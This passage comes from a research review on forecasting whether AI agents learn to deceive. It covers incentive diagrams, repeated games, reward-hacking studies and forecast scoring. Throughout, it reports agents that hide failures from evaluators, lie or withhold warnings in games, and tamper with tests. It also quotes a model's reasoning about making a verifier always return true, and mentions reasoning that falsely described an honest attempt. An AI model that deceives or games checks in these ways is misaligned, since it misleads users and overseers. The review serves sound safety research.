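Crew members were rewarded for moving listeners towards the right suspect, whether or not their individual statements were true. Invented evidence against the real impostor could do that as well as genuine evidence. A forecaster would have expected honesty from the crew because of their shared interests, but might have seen from a close reading of the reward formula that they could also fabricate evidence against the impostor.

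### When the evaluator sees only the result

An agent can have a reason to mislead even without an opponent. In ordinary training, an evaluator decides how much reward the agent gets, often after seeing only the final answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, attribute many deceptions by language models to this limited view. If the evaluator cannot tell a hidden failure from a success, an agent that hides its failure gets the same reward as one that succeeded.

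Their argument uses a 2024 result by Lang and colleagues. The true score of a way of behaving is the average score it would receive from someone who saw everything the agent did. The evaluation error is the average score from the actual evaluator minus the true score. A worse way of behaving can get the highest average score from the actual evaluator only if it increases this error by at least as much as it lowers the true score.

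Suppose an honest shopping agent finds the right product 70% of the time and admits failure otherwise. A dishonest one finds it 60% of the time but always reports success, and the evaluator checks only the report. The honest agent's true and observed scores are both 0.7, while the dishonest agent has a true score of 0.6 and an observed score of 1. Training on observed scores will favour the dishonest agent, even though no one mentioned deception in the task or the reward.

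Li and colleagues' remedy is a monitor, a second model that reads the whole record of the agent's actions and flags deception. A fixed verifier checks what the monitor flags and penalises the agent for each deception it confirms. In the shopping example, the dishonest agent makes a false report 40% of the time and gains 0.3 points on average. A penalty of more than 0.75 points per false report would make honesty the better choice if the monitor caught every one, but the penalty would have to exceed 1.5 points if it caught only half.

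They tested the method on models with four to eight billion parameters in role-playing, search and online shopping tasks, where several kinds of deception had emerged. It reduced deception in the role-playing tasks by 26% more than the best alternative. To predict deception before training begins, a designer can list what the evaluator will see and ask which failures would look the same as successes. This shows where deception could be rewarded, though whether a given model discovers it depends on how the model explores, as was the case in Werewolf.

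### How far models differ in the same game

The rules, payoffs and instructions in Diner's Dilemma were identical for all three models. When playing with copies of themselves, the Llama and GPT-5.2 agents broke about 98% and 97% of their announcements. Claude's average was somewhere between 20% and 33%, based on the round-by-round figures. A forecast based on the rules and payoffs alone would be the same for every model, so it would be wrong by more than 30 percentage points for at least one of them.

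Earlier training can determine whether a prompted model lies in a game, because nothing pushes the model towards an equilibrium. Two-player poker programs that use CFR depend less on their starting point, because their training pushes them towards an equilibrium wherever they start. Earlier training can make little difference when lying has an obvious use and no visible drawback, as in the bidding contests. The model's habits matter more when a game permits lying without requiring it, or when the benefit of lying is unclear.

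Knowing who made a model is not enough to predict whether it will lie in a game. In 2025, Every's organisers described a Claude model that would not betray anyone, but the Claude model in Payne's 2026 study built up trust and then exploited it. GPT-5.2 was mostly reliable in Payne's crises without deadlines but made false promises in nearly every round of Diner's Dilemma. Versions, games and prompts differed across these cases, so they cannot show which difference mattered. But they do show that a model's honesty in one game is poor evidence of its honesty in the next. A useful forecast would need observations of the particular model with the prompt, opponents and number of rounds it will actually face.

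## Calculating in advance whether deception pays, 2021 to 2026

A designer can calculate whether misleading others would raise an agent's score before the agent exists. The designer starts with what each player can see, which moves or messages could convey information to another player, what each player's score depends on, and how the others will respond. The gain from deception is the difference between the agent's best score with and without a rule against misleading anyone. In Kuhn's three-card poker, the gain was a ninth of a chip per hand for the player who acts second.

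### Drawing the incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out a way to draw a training setup, called a causal influence diagram. It has three kinds of node:

- A decision node is a choice the agent makes.
- A utility node is something that counts towards the agent's score.
- Every other node is a fact about the world that the agent does not choose directly.

An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses, so if a node has no arrow into the decision, its value is hidden from the agent.

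Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and scores points for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The system has what they call an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if its choice of posts affects the score through those opinions, apart from any other effect the posts have.

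They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the thing in question, to the score. If there is no path, the test rules the incentive out, whatever the numbers are. The test can't establish that an incentive exists, because a path shows only that some numbers would create one, and the real numbers may not.

To apply the test to deception, a designer looks for a path from an agent's action to its reward that runs through another player's decision. In poker, a bet affects whether the opponent folds, which affects who wins the chips. Most games with several players contain such a path, but honest persuasion uses the same one, so the path alone does not distinguish the two. In a game from Sahbane and colleagues, for example, a signaller sees a number and a target bets on what it is. The signaller usually scores when the target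 bets correctly, but one time in ten it can score more if the target bets on the wrong number.

Sahbane and colleagues trained the signaller as if its message could not affect the target. This had prevented deception in their war game, but in this game the signaller learned nothing, because influencing the target was its only way to score. A method that checked each new policy and rejected deceptive ones found the best honest policy in both games.

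### From the diagram to a verdict

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended the diagrams to several players, each with their own decisions and scores. In a structural causal game, a fixed rule sets the value of every node except the decisions, based on the nodes that point to it and a random input of its own. A researcher can then replay a game with the same random inputs and one thing changed.

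Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used these games in 2023 to define deception. As Sahbane and colleagues restate the definition, a player S deceives a player T about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision, in the sense that S would no longer favour its policy if the decision were certain anyway.
2. T believes the statement, and it is false. T believes it if T acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false.
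3. S does not believe the statement.

All three conditions concern what the players do or would do, so a program can check them.

Hammond and colleagues give an example that fits the definition. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only the worker's education and decides whether to hire. The worker gains 5 points by getting the job, but loses points by going to university, 1 if hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 points by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

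In the diagram, an arrow leads from the worker's character to the choice of education, but none leads from character to the firm's decision, so the firm cannot see the worker's character. A path runs from education through hiring to the worker's score. The worker may therefore have a reason to use education to influence the firm, and whether that means misleading the firm depends on the numbers in the model.

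Suppose half of all workers are hard-working and the firm hires only graduates. A lazy worker scores 5 − 2 = 3 by going to university and 0 by staying away, so lazy workers go. Hard workers also go, and score 4. The firm now sees only graduates, half of them lazy. Hiring one earns it 0.5 on average and rejecting one loses it 0.5, so it keeps hiring, and the two strategies form an equilibrium.

A lazy graduate meets all three conditions. The firm hires them, as it would hire someone it knew to be hard-working, but it would have rejected someone it knew to be lazy. The worker knows they are lazy, and would have skipped university if they had been sure of getting the job anyway. The worker's average score across both types, lazy and hard-working, is 3.5. If a rule kept lazy workers out of university and the firm still hired only graduates, the average would be 2. The gain from deception is therefore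 1.5.

The verdict depends on a broad definition of belief. The firm may know that exactly half of its graduates are lazy, but because it hires them all, it counts as believing that each one is hard-working.

### How the others respond

The result changes if only a fifth of workers are hard-working. The firm should hire a graduate only if the chance that the graduate is hard-working is at least one in three, so it shouldn't hire everyone. In equilibrium, half of the lazy workers go to university and the firm hires 40% of graduates. A lazy worker's expected payoff from university is then 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0, the same as from staying away, and a hard worker's is 1.

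If a publicly known rule kept lazy workers out of university, the firm would hire every graduate. The table gives the worker's average score over both types.

| How the firm behaves | Lazy workers may go to university | Lazy workers may not | Gain from deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hires every graduate | 3.2 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| Adjusts to who the graduates are | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

If the firm adjusts, being able to mislead it makes the worker worse off. An agent trained in this game still might not be honest, because nothing in the game enforces honesty and a lazy worker would gain by graduating if the firm trusted every graduate. In equilibrium, workers mislead the firm in 40% of games and earn less than they would if they couldn't mislead it. A designer therefore needs to ask both whether an honesty rule would lower the agent's score and whether the agent would stay honest without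 one.

Hammond and colleagues' framework can represent both rows of the table. It adds nodes for the players' strategies, so a researcher can change the rules before the players choose their strategies, letting them adapt, or afterwards, when they can't. Facebook's bargaining agent practised against a frozen partner, so its training resembled the first row, while self-play is closer to the second.

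### Opponents that learn from counts

Some opponents adapt in ways that a player can predict and exploit. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study opponents that respond only to how often a player has made each move. The main example is empirical risk minimisation, a standard learning rule that picks the action that would have scored best against all the player's past moves. The rule makes sense against someone whose moves follow fixed odds, but it does badly against a pool shark, who plays poorly until the stakes rise.

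Ahmadi and colleagues call a player honest if they announce fixed odds for their moves and keep to them. The deception bonus is the best total score a player can get from any sequence of moves, minus the best total they can get by keeping to announced odds. By this standard, bluffing in poker at a publicly known rate is not deception.

One of their games shows how the bonus arises. The table gives the player's score. The opponent's score is the reverse, except that C always earns the opponent a tiny amount.

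| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Player plays B** | +1 | −1 | 0 |

An honest player can do no better than to announce even odds. The opponent then chooses C, and the player scores 0.

If the player instead alternates, starting with B, the opponent has no history in the first round and picks A by default, so the player scores 1. Having seen one B, the opponent then picks B, but the player switches to A and scores again. The counts are now level, so the opponent picks C. The player plays B and scores nothing that round, but B is ahead again, so the opponent picks B next and the player scores with A. Over 100 rounds, the player earns 51 points instead of 0. They still play each move 50 times, so an observer who checked only the frequencies would see no difference from honest play.

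Ahmadi and colleagues also prove several general results:

- The bonus can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as in this game, and has no upper limit if the payoffs have none.
- Some games have no bonus, for instance when one action is best for the opponent whatever the player does, as in Diner's Dilemma.
- A player who always takes the best immediate score can miss a much better plan that starts with a sacrifice.
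- Repeating a short pattern of moves isn't always enough. In one game with five moves, the only payoff takes at least 12,901 rounds to reach. An agent exploring at random would almost certainly never find it, and a tester who stopped after 10,000 rounds would see nothing.

To see what is typical, researchers generated 500 random games for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in other games, where it stayed low, probably because a player can do well by simply announcing a plan when interests partly coincide. These averages give a forecaster a rough starting estimate, although developers don't choose training environments at random.

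### Why the best deception can be too hard to find

Ahmadi and colleagues proved that finding the player's best sequence of moves against empirical risk minimisation is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. Nobody knows a fast method for solving NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists think none exists. Finding a sequence that earns at least a tenth of the best score, or any other fixed fraction, is also NP-hard.

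The proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a game. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With three variables, the game lasts four rounds. The player uses the first three to set variables to true or false, then plays a move called Done, which wins an enormous prize if the opponent also plays Done.

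The opponent has one option for each variable, one for each clause, and Done. Before the last round, it compares how each would have scored so far:

- Done has a score of −3.
- A variable's option has −4 if the player set that variable exactly once, but at least −2 if they set it more than once.
- A clause's option has −4 or less if the player's choices satisfy the clause, and 0 if they don't.

The opponent picks the highest score, so it plays Done only if the player has set every variable once and satisfied every clause. The player must therefore solve the puzzle to win the prize. The number of possible assignments grows from eight with three variables to about 10³⁰ with 100.

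*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves a similar result for an opponent using a common rule that gradually adjusts the odds of choosing each action, so the difficulty does not depend on sudden switches between actions. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives another hardness proof, based on the problem of finding large sets of unconnected points in a network.

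These results concern the worst case, and many games are easier. Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method that tracks how often the player has made each move. Over 100 rounds, there are about 5,000 combinations of counts to check with two moves, which is trivial, but about 47 trillion with ten. If the opponent remembers only recent rounds, faster methods can guarantee at least half of the best score, as long as no payoff is negative.

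Showing that deception benefits an agent is easier than showing that it doesn't. One sequence of moves in which deception helps is enough, and anyone can check it by playing it out. A search that finds no such sequence is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one.

The agent faces the same obstacle, since its training also has limited computing time. It is unlikely to learn a deception that no feasible search could find. However, a company usually uses far more computing power to train an agent than to predict what it will do, so the agent may learn a deception that the forecast missed.

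### Other limits of the calculation

Even a game that is easy to solve may have several equilibria. The job market where half of the workers are hard-working has another equilibrium, in which nobody goes to university, the firm hires everyone, and every worker scores 5. The same rules and payoffs therefore allow one equilibrium in which every lazy worker misleads the firm and another in which none does.

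Hammond and colleagues met this problem in a model of the British home insurance market. The share of customers who switched firms could be 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%, depending on what customers did when both choices were equally good. They averaged the four figures as if they were equally likely, an assumption a forecaster would have to justify. The model was still useful for checking a prediction by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, that existing customers would pay less if insurers had to charge them the same as new ones. In the model, their price rose from £244 to either £250 or £288.

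Real games can also be too large for exact calculation, as Stratego was for DeepNash's developers. A designer may also not know how opponents will respond. In Diplomacy, the best time to betray an ally depended on whether the other players would retaliate. Ahmadi and colleagues offer a method for a player who has only a list of possible opponents. It tries the best deception against each one and gradually favours the deceptions that work. In a long game it earns at least about half of the best possible score, but only if the real opponent is on the list and the game has a neutral move that clears the opponent's memory. Neither condition holds when the opponents are people bargaining or playing Diplomacy.

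A diagram can also fail to show an incentive to manipulate when the reward is learned or comes from human judgement. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding their recommendation system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. In the diagram, this removes the path through the user's changed opinions. But if the model learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, it could reward the same manipulation, and the diagram would not show it.

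The robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball is a similar case. A designer who assumed that approval depended on grasping the ball, rather than on what the camera showed, would have found no incentive for the robot to deceive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst must already know the causal links, and that the diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is.

### Is the direction of the incentive enough?

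A designer who only wants a warning may not need to know exactly how much deception would raise an agent's score. Knowing that it would raise the score at all might be reason enough to expect deception. Chen and colleagues take a strong version of this view, claiming that capable systems with an incentive to deceive inevitably do so.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can test this. Four language-model agents each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food, and anyone who enters the fourth, the death room, loses a point. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two who share score 1 each, and three or more score 0. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone knows. The instructions tell the agents to maximise their scores and describe the informed agent's knowledge as secret, but never tell that agent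 to deceive.

Under these payoffs, the informed agent has a modest reason to mislead the others. If everyone believes a warning and the agents spread out as evenly as possible, two score 2 and two score 1, for an average of 1.5. If one agent enters the death room instead, the other three can score 2 each. The informed agent therefore gains about half a point by misleading the others, or nothing if it can warn them and still get a room to itself.

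Eight leading models each played the informed agent 49 times. Casey and colleagues count silence as deception if it leaves the others in danger. By that broad standard, every model deceived in some runs and the overall rate was 73%, so a warning would have been justified for all eight. But the rate ranged from 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Grok 4.6 and two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The models also deceived in different ways. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, while Grok 4.6 usually just withheld what it knew.

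Deception brought little advantage in these runs. The informed agent had a food room to itself 91% of the time, and this rate differed little between honest and deceptive runs, partly because the other agents often ignored warnings. Even when the informed agent named the death room, at least one agent entered it in 81% of runs.

Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which. The payoffs stayed the same, but deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other agents now almost always heeded honest warnings. This probably put honest agents at a greater disadvantage, since it left four agents competing for three rooms, yet most models became more honest. But false statements became the main form of deception in 42 of 392 runs, up from one. In nearly all of those runs, the informed agent denied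 knowing anything when the others asked.

A warning based on the direction of the incentive would have missed these changes. Such a warning can also fail to predict which lies agents tell. In a game about sharing resources, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents often lied about their plans but almost never backstabbed one another, which it describes as the worst form of lying. Models may also be more truthful than their payoffs reward. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) offers a way to test this by comparing models' advice with the exact equilibrium of a cheap-talk game.

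The warning can also miss cases. The Llama agents in Diner's Dilemma, for example, broke their announcements and lowered their own scores by doing so. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* classifies broken promises by their effect on the agent's own score and on the group, which separates cases like this one from promises that an agent breaks for gain.

The calculation better predicted how much honesty would lower an agent's score. In a separate experiment, Casey and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the informed agent. It deceived in 86% of runs and had a food room to itself in 80%. They then adjusted its internal activity to make it more honest. At the strongest setting it never deceived, but it had a room to itself in only 27% of runs. If it shared with one other agent in the remaining runs, its average score fell from 1.8 to about 1.3, close to the half-point drop that the payoffs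 imply. The other agents also responded faster than Qwen did, which may have added to the drop.

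## Forecasting what training will produce, 2022 to 2026

An incentive calculation gives the score an agent could get by misleading others, but training may produce an agent that never learns to mislead. A forecaster therefore has to predict both which behaviors the reward favors and which of them a particular agent will learn.

Many recent forecasts concern reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. A program that tampers with its own tests misleads anyone who relies on them, much like the robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball. The comparison with games is imperfect because an opponent, unlike a fixed test, may adapt.

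### Why learning departs from the incentive

Reinforcement learning can reward only what an agent has tried. Suppose a model would tell a certain lie once in 1,000 attempts. A training step with 256 attempts has a 23% chance of including the lie, and a step with 1,024 has a 64% chance. Once the lie appears and scores well, training makes it more common.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models that played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to cheat. The models often needed several games to discover the cheat, so their first games looked honest. Once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again.

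Some models barely respond to an incentive to cheat. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and had more trouble than they expected getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used, from Alibaba, tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples of cheating.

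The data a model imitates also affects what it tries. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the test. When about 1% of the examples in the imitation stage showed cheating, large models cheated nearly 100% of the time after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, but models that skipped the imitation stage did not.

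The strength of optimisation matters too. It depends on how long training lasts, how large each update is, and whether the agent is penalised for drifting away from its starting model, as AlphaStar was. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with such a penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning falsely described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty changed the form of the dishonesty, which someone who expected it only to reduce cheating would not have predicted.

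### Early predictions about larger models

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that developers could predict a large model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, but not its specific capabilities or outputs. Later evidence mostly supports them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance on 28 of them did not follow a regular trend as models improved. Larger models did worse on some of these tasks, and results on others were noisy or jumped suddenly.

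Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) that people could predict some new behaviours. He suggested looking for abilities that would lower a model's training loss but that existing models lacked, and for complicated strategies that might start to outperform simple ones as models grew. One candidate was deceiving human reviewers, which he expected to become more likely as models learned more about their reviewers, held longer conversations and became able to act on the internet.

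Steinhardt also explained why deception might appear suddenly. Suppose reviewers give a good honest answer 6 out of 7, a deceptive answer that fools them 6.5, and a deceptive answer that they catch 1. If deception succeeds with probability p, its average score is 6.5p + (1 − p), which exceeds 6 only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A model's best strategy would therefore switch from always being honest to always deceiving as its success rate rose from 90% to 92%. He added that the change would be smoother in practice, because some questions are easier to lie about than others. The threshold also depends on the penalty. If a lie that reviewers caught still scored 5, deception would outscore honesty once it succeeded more than about 67% of the time.

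Steinhardt gave a probability of more than 50% that deception and long-term planning would lead to reward hacking in future models. This kind of behaviour did appear. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the reasoning of OpenAI models that decided to cheat during training, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true." But Steinhardt gave no deadline or minimum rate of reward hacking, so his forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

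The evidence on how scale affects deception is mixed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes Hagendorff's research, in which GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies that a version of GPT-3 could not manage even in simple scenarios. It is unclear whether size, data or training methods caused the improvement. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which measured deception on prompts that did not encourage it, found that larger open models tended to be slightly more honest. Size accounted for only about a third of the variation between models, and newer versions were more deceptive in some families and less deceptive in others.

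These findings are compatible, because a model can become better at deceiving without doing it more often. One possible reason is that, below Steinhardt's threshold, a model that has become better at deceiving still gains more from honesty. Forecasters who say deception will "increase with scale" therefore need to specify whether they mean that models will become better at deceiving or will do it more often.

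### Extrapolating from pilot runs

A developer can train small agents first and use them to predict what a larger one will do, but only if the small runs are reliable guides. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied how to predict the loss of language models with up to 268 million parameters from models with 4 to 34 million. Their success depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned each small model's settings, such as the learning rate. They could find no reliable trend with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size. The trend became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

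Lourie and colleagues found that small models were harder to tune. Only 7.9% of combinations of training settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, against 28.1% at 134 million. A pilot agent may therefore be honest only because its developers tuned it badly and it learned little. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors build up when a forecaster extends a trend to much larger models. Their study measured loss, which is more regular than behaviour.

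In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) applied the idea to misbehaviour. They trained models on coding problems with a loophole. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not show the function, so a model could write its own version that approved a wrong answer. They wanted to predict the onset of hacking, which they defined as the first training step in which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole.

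Their simulator does not train a model. For each coding problem, it keeps the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else, and it repeats two operations:

1. It draws a batch of imaginary attempts from those probabilities.
2. It updates the probabilities for every problem. In simplified form, each new probability is proportional to αs + β, where s is the old probability, α strengthens or weakens an existing tendency, and β adds a tendency spread from other problems. Both depend on the attempts just drawn.

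Deng and colleagues estimated α and β from ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then measured how a model with 4 billion parameters behaved before reinforcement learning, and simulated its training 100 times under each of eight recipes. A recipe covers the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate. For comparison, they trained the larger model ten times under each recipe.

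| Method | Average error in the typical onset | Correlation between predicted and actual order of the recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, based on ten small runs | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the larger model under the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Simulation predicted onset more accurately than direct observation because onset varied greatly between runs of the same recipe, so five runs gave a noisy estimate. The ten small runs used for simulation also took only about 133 hours of computing on one graphics processor, while five large runs of all eight recipes would take nearly 2,000. Both methods look more accurate than they otherwise would because they predicted one recipe with no error, probably because hacking never took over before training ended. Without that recipe, the errors are about 12.9% for simulation and 26.9% for direct observation.

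The initial rate of hacking was, on its own, a poor predictor of when hacking would take over. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. Hacking took over sooner when training began with easy problems. It also took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, as expected, since more attempts give more chances to find a hack. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking took over 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings.

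These are forecasts of when a known kind of misbehaviour will become common. The researchers already knew about the loophole, had a program that could detect its use, and had watched small models exploit it. A similar simulator could perhaps predict when a bargaining agent would start to feign interest, but in self-play it would have to track changes in both the agent and its partner.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

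A pilot agent might tell a damaging lie so rarely that a test misses it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, devised a way to estimate such risks from small samples. They measure the probability, however small, that each test prompt produces the behaviour, and track how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

The researchers calculate the score −log(−log p) for a prompt with probability p. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

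For instance, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −3 to −2. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

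Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, their estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. They also tried 100,000 instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and predicted how likely the worst instruction was to make the model choose options such as seeking power. Those forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average.

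The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the later prompts, and it needs a trained model. Before reinforcement learning, a developer could still apply it to the imitation model that training will start from. The developer could then estimate whether a lie is likely to appear during exploration, but not whether training will reinforce it.

### Reading the training data

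When a model learns by imitation, a forecaster can examine the training examples themselves. One way is to use persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers start from a description of a trait, then average the model's internal activity when it expresses the trait and when it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector, a direction in the model's activity. If a set of training examples produces activity far along the direction for flattery, for example, training on it may make the model more flattering.

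This method may not work in general. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight such directions to compare two kinds of training text that implanted the same false facts. Only the direction for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, separated the two kinds for every fact, and the researchers could not tell whether it reflected the misbehaviour they cared about. The method also cannot flag a trait that nobody thought to include. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the directions also change during a model's first stage of training, mostly early on.

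Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict how much training would change a model's behavior. They averaged the internal activity that a set of training examples produced, added a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, and counted the answers. In one experiment, the examples carried a hidden preference, although people and language models had checked that they looked unrelated to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred thing.

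| Preference | Before training | Predicted after training | Actual after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third is in the right direction but far too small, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the preference for New York, so the hidden signal probably had little to do with the fall. Over the four cases, the predictions missed by 40.5 percentage points on average, while predicting no change would have missed by 46.

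Even this small advantage may be overstated, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result as the prediction. Someone forecasting a real training run would have to choose the multiple without knowing which one would work.

### Forecasts with a score

To compare forecasts fairly, researchers need a rule for scoring probabilities, such as the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

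The rule rewards people for stating what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the average penalty to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 0.5.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a large set of scored questions about fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each question asks whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets would clearly increase one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. The researchers found the answers by giving the models 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning.

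Their best forecaster combines four pieces of information available before training:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour emerged in other training runs;
- how consistently the dataset encourages it, in the judgement of a language model that reads the data;
- how strongly the dataset encourages any of the 16 kinds;
- how often the untrained model already chooses the bad answer.

They tested it on the five most capable models and on datasets it had not seen. Its Brier score was 0.134. About 80% of the time, it assigned a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour emerged than to one where it didn't. Leading language models that read a sample of the data and stated a probability scored between 48% and 65% on the same comparison, where guessing would give 50%.

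Misbehaviour emerged in only about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who knew that rate and always predicted 0.22 would score about 0.172, which is a stricter baseline than 0.25. Reading the data and models reduced the score by roughly a fifth, to 0.134. When the researchers gave the same four pieces of information to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it choose the probability, it ranked the cases almost as well but scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

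The multiple-choice questions are also only a proxy for behaviour. The researchers used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, and models trained on the rest usually chose fewer bad answers. In longer simulated conversations, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. All the training was by imitation, on 1,000 examples, so the results may not apply to an agent that learns from winning.

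OpenAI researchers have scored forecasts made at a later stage, before a model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its behaviour with real users.

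Across several models, when the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

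Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, not to changes in what users asked. They already knew the form of dishonesty from GPT-5.1 and had a finished model to test. Predicting a rate before training is harder because the forecaster has neither advantage.

### The cases that never became examples

Surveys of known deceptions, such as the one by Park and colleagues, leave out systems that stayed honest despite an incentive to lie. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* attributes deception to an incentive, an outside trigger, and the ability to perceive, plan and act, but it also doesn't show how many honest systems had all three.

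Suppose researchers train agents in 100 environments. Lying would benefit the agents in 60 of them, and in 30 of those the agents learn to lie. Lying would not benefit the agents in the other 40, but in two of those they learn to lie anyway.

| | Agents lie | Agents stay honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lying would pay** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Lying would not pay** | 2 | 38 | 40 |

A forecaster who raised an alarm at every incentive would be wrong half the time, even though 94% of the 32 deceptive cases involved an incentive. A survey of those cases alone could make incentives seem to predict deception very well, because it would leave out every agent that stayed honest despite an incentive, even if there were 300 of them.

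Researchers who fail to produce deception may also have less reason to publish. EleutherAI's difficulty in eliciting cheating is useful partly because it did not match expectations. The foraging robots are another useful case, because it was a surprise that they kept giving away some information about the location of food.

To get a fair sample, researchers would list the environments before seeing any results. The list would include games where lying helps, games where it doesn't, and games where it's unclear whether it does. Researchers would write down their forecasts, train several kinds of learner more than once in each environment, and test every agent for dishonesty in the same way. They would then report the results for all the agents, including the honest ones.

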